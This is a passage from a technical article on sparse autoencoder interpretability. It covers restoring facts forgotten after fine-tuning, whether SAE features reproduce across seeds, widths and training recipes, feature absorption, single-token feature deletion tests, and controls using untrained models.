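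The experiment shows that SAE features can help choose weights whose removal disrupts a set of facts, with less damage than one neuron-based method causes. Setting the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero in the same layers would show how much of the disruption depended on which weights were chosen. The facts were also added recently, through fine-tuning, and a model may store them differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in its original training data, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

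### Lost facts that are still in the weights

A model that fails to give an answer may still have it stored in its weights. Dimakopoulos and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on seven equal-sized sets of questions, varying the share of answers the model didn't already know from 0 to 100 percent. They then asked the models about other facts.

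Learning unknown facts made the models worse at recalling old ones. Llama answered 33.3 percent of the questions correctly after long training on known facts only, but 17.8 percent after equally long training on unknown facts only.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues applied existing SAEs to the middle layer of every fine-tuned version to see what had changed inside the models. They used their method, MoRFI, to find features whose average activation rises or falls steadily as the share of unknown facts increases. This selected between 0.5 and 2.2 percent of the SAE's features for each direction of change. They then steered the worst versions with these features, one at a time, tuning the strength for each.

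Steering the best feature in Llama raised accuracy from 17.8 to 23.8 percent, restoring about 39 percent of the accuracy lost from 33.3 percent. Features whose activations had not changed during fine-tuning mostly had little effect on accuracy or lowered it. For the leading features in all three models, the version trained on known facts also got between 72 and 87 percent of the recovered answers right. One of the paper's captions incorrectly describes these percentages as the share of lost accuracy that steering restored, which was only 39 percent for the best Llama result.

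Many of the recovered facts were geographical. The relations that benefited most were an entity's country, the capital of a place and the country where something originated. According to Neuronpedia, two of the leading Llama features respond to locations. Steering with one of them improved many different answers, so the feature can't contain each answer. It more likely helps the model retrieve facts stored in other weights.

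Better guessing could explain some of the improvement. Country of origin accounted for more than half of the recovery with one Llama feature, and a model that names common countries more often will get some of those questions right. The version trained on known facts would also get many of the same questions right, so the overlap between the two doesn't rule out guessing. Comparing the gains with those from always giving each relation's most common answer would help show how much guessing contributes.

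If even part of the recovery with steering is genuine, the weights still contained facts that the fine-tuned models no longer produced. Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting, however. The best steering strengths pushed features well past their values in the version trained on known facts, so steering didn't simply restore those values. The study also doesn't show where the new facts are stored, because it tested recall of old ones.

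The same check would make an erasure experiment more convincing. After editing a model with FeatureEdit, a researcher could tune a steering direction on some of the erased social security numbers and test it on the rest. If the model then produced the remaining numbers, the edit had only blocked access to them, because one fixed direction can't supply hundreds of unrelated numbers.

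## Repeating the test with another autoencoder

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can divide its vectors into different features. If deleting a Paris feature stops a model from correctly locating the Eiffel Tower, that result holds even if another SAE has no such feature, because the model did depend on the direction the researcher removed. But the second SAE can cast doubt on the claim that the Paris feature is one of the model's own units of knowledge rather than one of many ways to divide up the vector.

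### Whether the model still knows the fact

The easiest check doesn't require a second SAE. The researcher replaces the vector at the entity's name with the SAE's reconstruction of it, without editing any features, and asks the model for the fact. If the model can no longer answer, the reconstruction is missing something that recall depends on.

SAE developers usually report a more general measure, which *SAEBench* calls loss recovered:

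loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and H₀ is the loss when the vector is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.975 for a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 features.

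A score can be that high even if the reconstruction removes many facts. Suppose the original loss is 3 and zeroing the vector raises it to 11. A score of 0.975 then means a loss of 3.2 with the reconstruction. If the extra 0.2 is spread evenly across tokens, it lowers the probability of each correct token by about 18 percent. If it all falls on one token in 50, the loss on those tokens rises by 10, and the model is almost certain to get them wrong.

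Chaudhary and Geiger measured the damage directly for the 40 cities in their swapping experiment, all of which GPT-2 small could locate correctly without an SAE. For each of the experiment's two sets of prompts, the table shows the percentage of questions the model still answered correctly using the SAE's reconstruction without any swap. The error is the average squared error on the first set.

| SAE | Layer 1: correct (%) | Layer 1: error | Layer 5: correct (%) | Layer 5: error |
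|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95 / 95 | 152 | 88 / 90 | 644 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 56 / 47 | 551 | 77 / 86 | 937 |
| Apollo Research's SAE, first version | 67 / 35 | 2,245 | 83 / 61 | 2,353 |
| Apollo Research's SAE, second version | 1 / 0 | 2,130 | 84 / 76 | 2,383 |

At layer 1, the model kept 95 percent of its city knowledge with one SAE and almost none with another. The size of an SAE's error poorly predicts how much knowledge the model loses. The two Apollo SAEs have similar errors at layer 1 but very different effects on the first set of prompts. At layer 5, both do nearly as well on that set as the OpenAI SAE, despite errors more than three times as large. Apollo trained its SAEs to preserve the model's output, which may explain why their large errors did little harm at layer 5.

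The lowest figures may not be reliable. When Chaudhary and Geiger swapped features using the second Apollo SAE at layer 1, the model gave the new country in 86 percent of cases, which is hard to explain if the reconstruction had removed the model's knowledge of countries. The trained mask might have found combinations of features that work better than an unedited reconstruction, but such a large gap suggests that the two measurements differed in some other way. The tables may also contain a copying mistake, since two of the Apollo error figures for the second set of prompts, 2,576 and 2,318, appear at both layers.

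### Another random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. Changing the seed is the smallest change to training that produces a second SAE, so one might expect both SAEs to learn nearly the same features.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which introduced the Apollo SAEs, reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order and matched each feature in one SAE to one in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

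By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs increased the share of matched features slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. These SAEs took their input from MLPs. Residual-stream SAEs overlapped less in two of the three smaller models that Paulo and Belrose compared.

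Overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones, rose with longer training, and fell as the number of features grew. The earlier studies that found over 90 percent agreement in GPT-2 used smaller ReLU SAEs, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short fragments inside longer words. A good label is therefore little evidence that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

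Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a reason not to treat every unmatched feature as a failure. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare strings of text. But groups of unstable features often covered the same few dimensions in every SAE, although each SAE divided those dimensions differently among its features.

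Suppose a model represents the location of French landmarks in three dimensions. One SAE might have three features at right angles, while a second SAE has a feature pointing midway between them. That feature's cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58, so none would count as a match, although both SAEs capture the same information. Deleting the whole group of landmark features in each SAE is a fairer comparison than deleting the closest single feature.

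Similar overall performance doesn't show that two SAEs have learned the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

To repeat a landmark test, a researcher should select features in the second SAE from scratch, using the original selection prompts and rule, and then test them on the held-out prompts. Searching the second SAE for a feature that gives the desired result would almost guarantee success. Because the two SAEs are expected to share so few features, failing to find a match for one feature is unremarkable, but finding a match with the same effect is fairly strong evidence.

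Some public SAEs can't be used for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between two of them may be partly due to their shared starting point.

### Another width

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small that had between 768 and 98,304 features. They classed a feature in a larger SAE as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every feature in a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 percent) were novel compared with the smallest.

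Adding novel features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. One novel feature fired on the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this feature, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding a feature that resembled an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse because the same information was then counted twice. A small SAE with no Paris feature may therefore be missing information about Paris, or it may express that information through broader features.

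Larger SAEs also tend to combine concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The training penalty favours the second arrangement even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

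Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E".

This result bears on whether an entity feature can carry facts. If the Einstein direction contains part of a general direction for Germany, switching the feature on adds some information about his nationality as well as his identity. An Eiffel Tower feature in a wide SAE might contain a Paris component in the same way. But the components explained only 55 percent of the variation among the directions, and a language model wrote their labels. GPT-4o-mini used the labels of a feature's components to pick that feature out of five, and was right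 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Leask and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the German component to recall where Einstein came from. A researcher could test this by removing only that component from the feature's contribution.

### Why a France feature may be silent on "Paris"

Suppose a narrow SAE has one feature for France. A wider one might replace it with separate features for French cities, food and politics. Researchers call this feature splitting. It usually does little harm because anyone who looks for the new features can find them and test them together.

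Absorption, described earlier, is harder to notice. The France feature is still in the wider SAE and still fires on "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Bordeaux", but on "Paris" a Paris feature fires instead.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that training rewards this arrangement when one concept always accompanies another. Applied to this example, their argument starts with a direction f for France and a direction p for Paris, at right angles and of length 1. The vector at "Lyon" contains f, and the vector at "Paris" contains f + p. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The two features then behave as follows:

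| | Activation at "Lyon" | Activation at "Paris" | What the feature writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France feature | 1 | 1 − δ | f |
| Paris feature | 0 | 1 | p + δf |

At "Paris", the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f + p + δf = f + p, which is exact for any δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest when δ is 1, which turns the France feature off. If 1,000 tokens in the training text refer to France and 300 of them are "Paris", full absorption cuts the total activation from 1,300 to 1,000 without making the reconstruction less accurate.

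Chanin and colleagues found that absorption can be partial when a concept's strength varies, as it often does in real data. In one simulation, the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. A France feature might therefore activate weakly on "Paris" because the Paris feature already supplies most of the same direction, rather than because of interference or because the France feature responds only loosely to France.

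Their main evidence from language models concerns spelling. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature seems to represent words that start with "S". Its F1 score is 0.81, a measure that combines precision and recall. But the feature doesn't fire on "short", although the model encodes the fact that the word starts with "S". A feature for the word "short" fires instead.

To show that the "short" feature had taken over the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect words starting with "S". The feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting it reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than deleting any other feature. If they removed the part of its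 direction that lay along the probe before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. *SAEBench* also found that it increased with width, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Both papers measured absorption in features for a word's first letter, so the rate for features about countries and cities could be quite different.

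Absorption can reverse the result of a deletion test. Suppose the prompt is "Paris is in the country of" and a Paris feature has absorbed the France feature, leaving it inactive at "Paris". Deleting the France feature there subtracts nothing, and the model still answers "France", so a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use France information in recall. Deleting the Paris feature removes that information along with everything else the feature carries, so the feature looks as if it only identifies the city. In a narrower SAE with no Paris feature, deleting the France feature could change the answer, even though the model is the same.

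One possible remedy, based on the "short" experiment, is to train a probe for France on many French places, then look for narrower features that fire on "Paris" and contribute to the probe's direction. A researcher can then delete the France feature and only the part of the narrower features' contributions that lies along that direction. This tests whether the model uses the information, however the SAE has divided it.

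### Another training recipe

SAEs from different developers can differ in activation function, width, training text and scaling at once. They are hard to compare feature by feature because two features with similar labels may not represent the same thing. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) simplified the problem in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by looking for features that respond to a single word. They searched 3.9 million features from public SAEs for six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

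They used two methods to find these features. One looks at the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly and calculates

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. A feature qualifies if its gap is at least 0.3, at least 60 percent of the 20 entries are forms of one word, and the top token is a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 features met this standard, including one for "Manhattan" with a gap of 0.48. Of these, 91 percent were in the first layer.

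Activations weren't comparable across all the SAEs, so Cho and colleagues used another method to choose features for deletion. They compared each decoder direction with the initial vector of every token in the model's vocabulary. They chose a feature if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.2 and stood out from the second-best match more clearly than the best match did for 99 percent of features in the same layer.

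They then deleted each feature wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in the model's logit for the feature's own token. The controls were other features from the same SAE with similar activations. The tests covered every available layer in seven combinations of model and SAE set, for a total of 208 layers. In 178 of them, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting controls.

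Cho and colleagues also measured recovery by projecting the edited vector onto the vocabulary at the same layer and counting how often the token stayed within twice its original rank, with some allowance for tokens already near the top. The table includes BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens, and LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

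| Model | SAE set | Layers with a significant effect | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5 |

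Under LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98 percent of the time. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that each LlamaScope feature is locally redundant, meaning that other features hold the same information. They tested LlamaScope only on Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and the other SAEs only on Gemma and GPT-2, so the difference in results could come from the models. They nevertheless present the contrast as holding for the same base model.

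Redundancy is also a doubtful explanation for the high recovery. Deleting a LlamaScope feature in Llama lowered the token's logit by a median of 0.37, compared with 0.002 for Gemma Scope features in Gemma 2 2B. A token that leads by a wide margin can keep its rank even if its logit falls a lot, so high recovery doesn't necessarily mean that other features replaced the lost information.

Comparing Gemma Scope with BatchTopK is more informative because both sets cover the same two models. For 627 pairs of features matched by token and layer, recovery was almost identical, at 65.6 and 67.5 percent. But deleting the BatchTopK feature moved the token's rank further on average and disrupted later layers more. At layer 22, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The measured importance of even a one-word feature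 can therefore depend heavily on the SAE.

Activation functions alone don't seem to explain these differences. In SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting JumpReLU features did more damage than deleting TopK features. But in the larger comparison, deleting features from Gemma Scope, which also uses JumpReLU, had weaker effects than deleting BatchTopK features. Cho and colleagues suspect that other aspects of how the SAEs were trained contribute to the differences.

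The effect of a deletion also depended on the layer. In the Gemma models, deletions in early layers disrupted more of what followed, while deletions in late layers had a larger direct effect on the output. In Llama, by contrast, the largest average drop, 1.83 logits, was at the second layer.

Deleting a feature for a proper noun had a small effect. It lowered the token's logit by 0.070 on average, which reduces the token's odds by about 7 percent, and only 13 percent of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Deleting a feature for a number lowered the logit by 0.522 on average, and 58 percent of the number features changed it by more than 0.1.

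Even a large effect on this measure wouldn't show that a feature is used in factual recall. Cho and colleagues measured the logit at the position where the feature fires, so for a Paris feature they measured how strongly the model expects another "Paris" right after "Paris". A feature could have almost no effect on that logit and still be essential for recalling that Paris is in France.

They also leave multi-token names and features that combine concepts to future work. They think more complex features are probably at least as unstable across SAEs, but they present this as an argument about scope and say they haven't demonstrated it. An Eiffel Tower feature is more complex because it has a multi-token name and combines concepts. Their advice to repeat the deletion tests after switching to a different set of SAEs still applies to it.

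### An autoencoder for an untrained model

The remaining check is to give the language model random weights, run the same text through it, train an SAE with the same settings, and repeat the tests that require only activations. A model with random weights has learned no facts, so stored knowledge can't explain its features' scores.

Some features found in an untrained model could still look convincing. Each token starts with its own vector even without training, and attention mixes in vectors from earlier tokens. The vector at "Tower" therefore depends on whether "Eiffel" came before it, and an SAE could learn a feature for the combination. Heap, Lawson and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, cited in *SAEBench*, that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers. A related control replaces the trained SAE with random baselines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, these baselines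 scored almost as high for interpretability as trained SAEs.

A feature that groups Paris landmarks together is better evidence of knowledge, because an untrained model hasn't learned where the landmarks are. The control shows how closely shared words and spelling can reproduce such a grouping. In the invented test of a "landmarks in Paris" feature, precision was 60 percent and the base rate was 25 percent. If the best feature from an untrained model reached 50 percent on the same names, most of the apparent knowledge of location could come from the names themselves. The researcher has to search the same number of features in both SAEs, because the best of 16,000 will match a short list fairly well by luck.

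A stricter version keeps the trained initial vectors for tokens and randomises only the layers. Those vectors may already place "Louvre" near "Paris" because the two words often occur together in text. If a Paris feature passes the list test in the trained model but not in this one, its success depends on something the layers learned. If it passes in both, the trained token vectors may be enough to explain the result, which is then no evidence that an MLP stores the landmarks' location.
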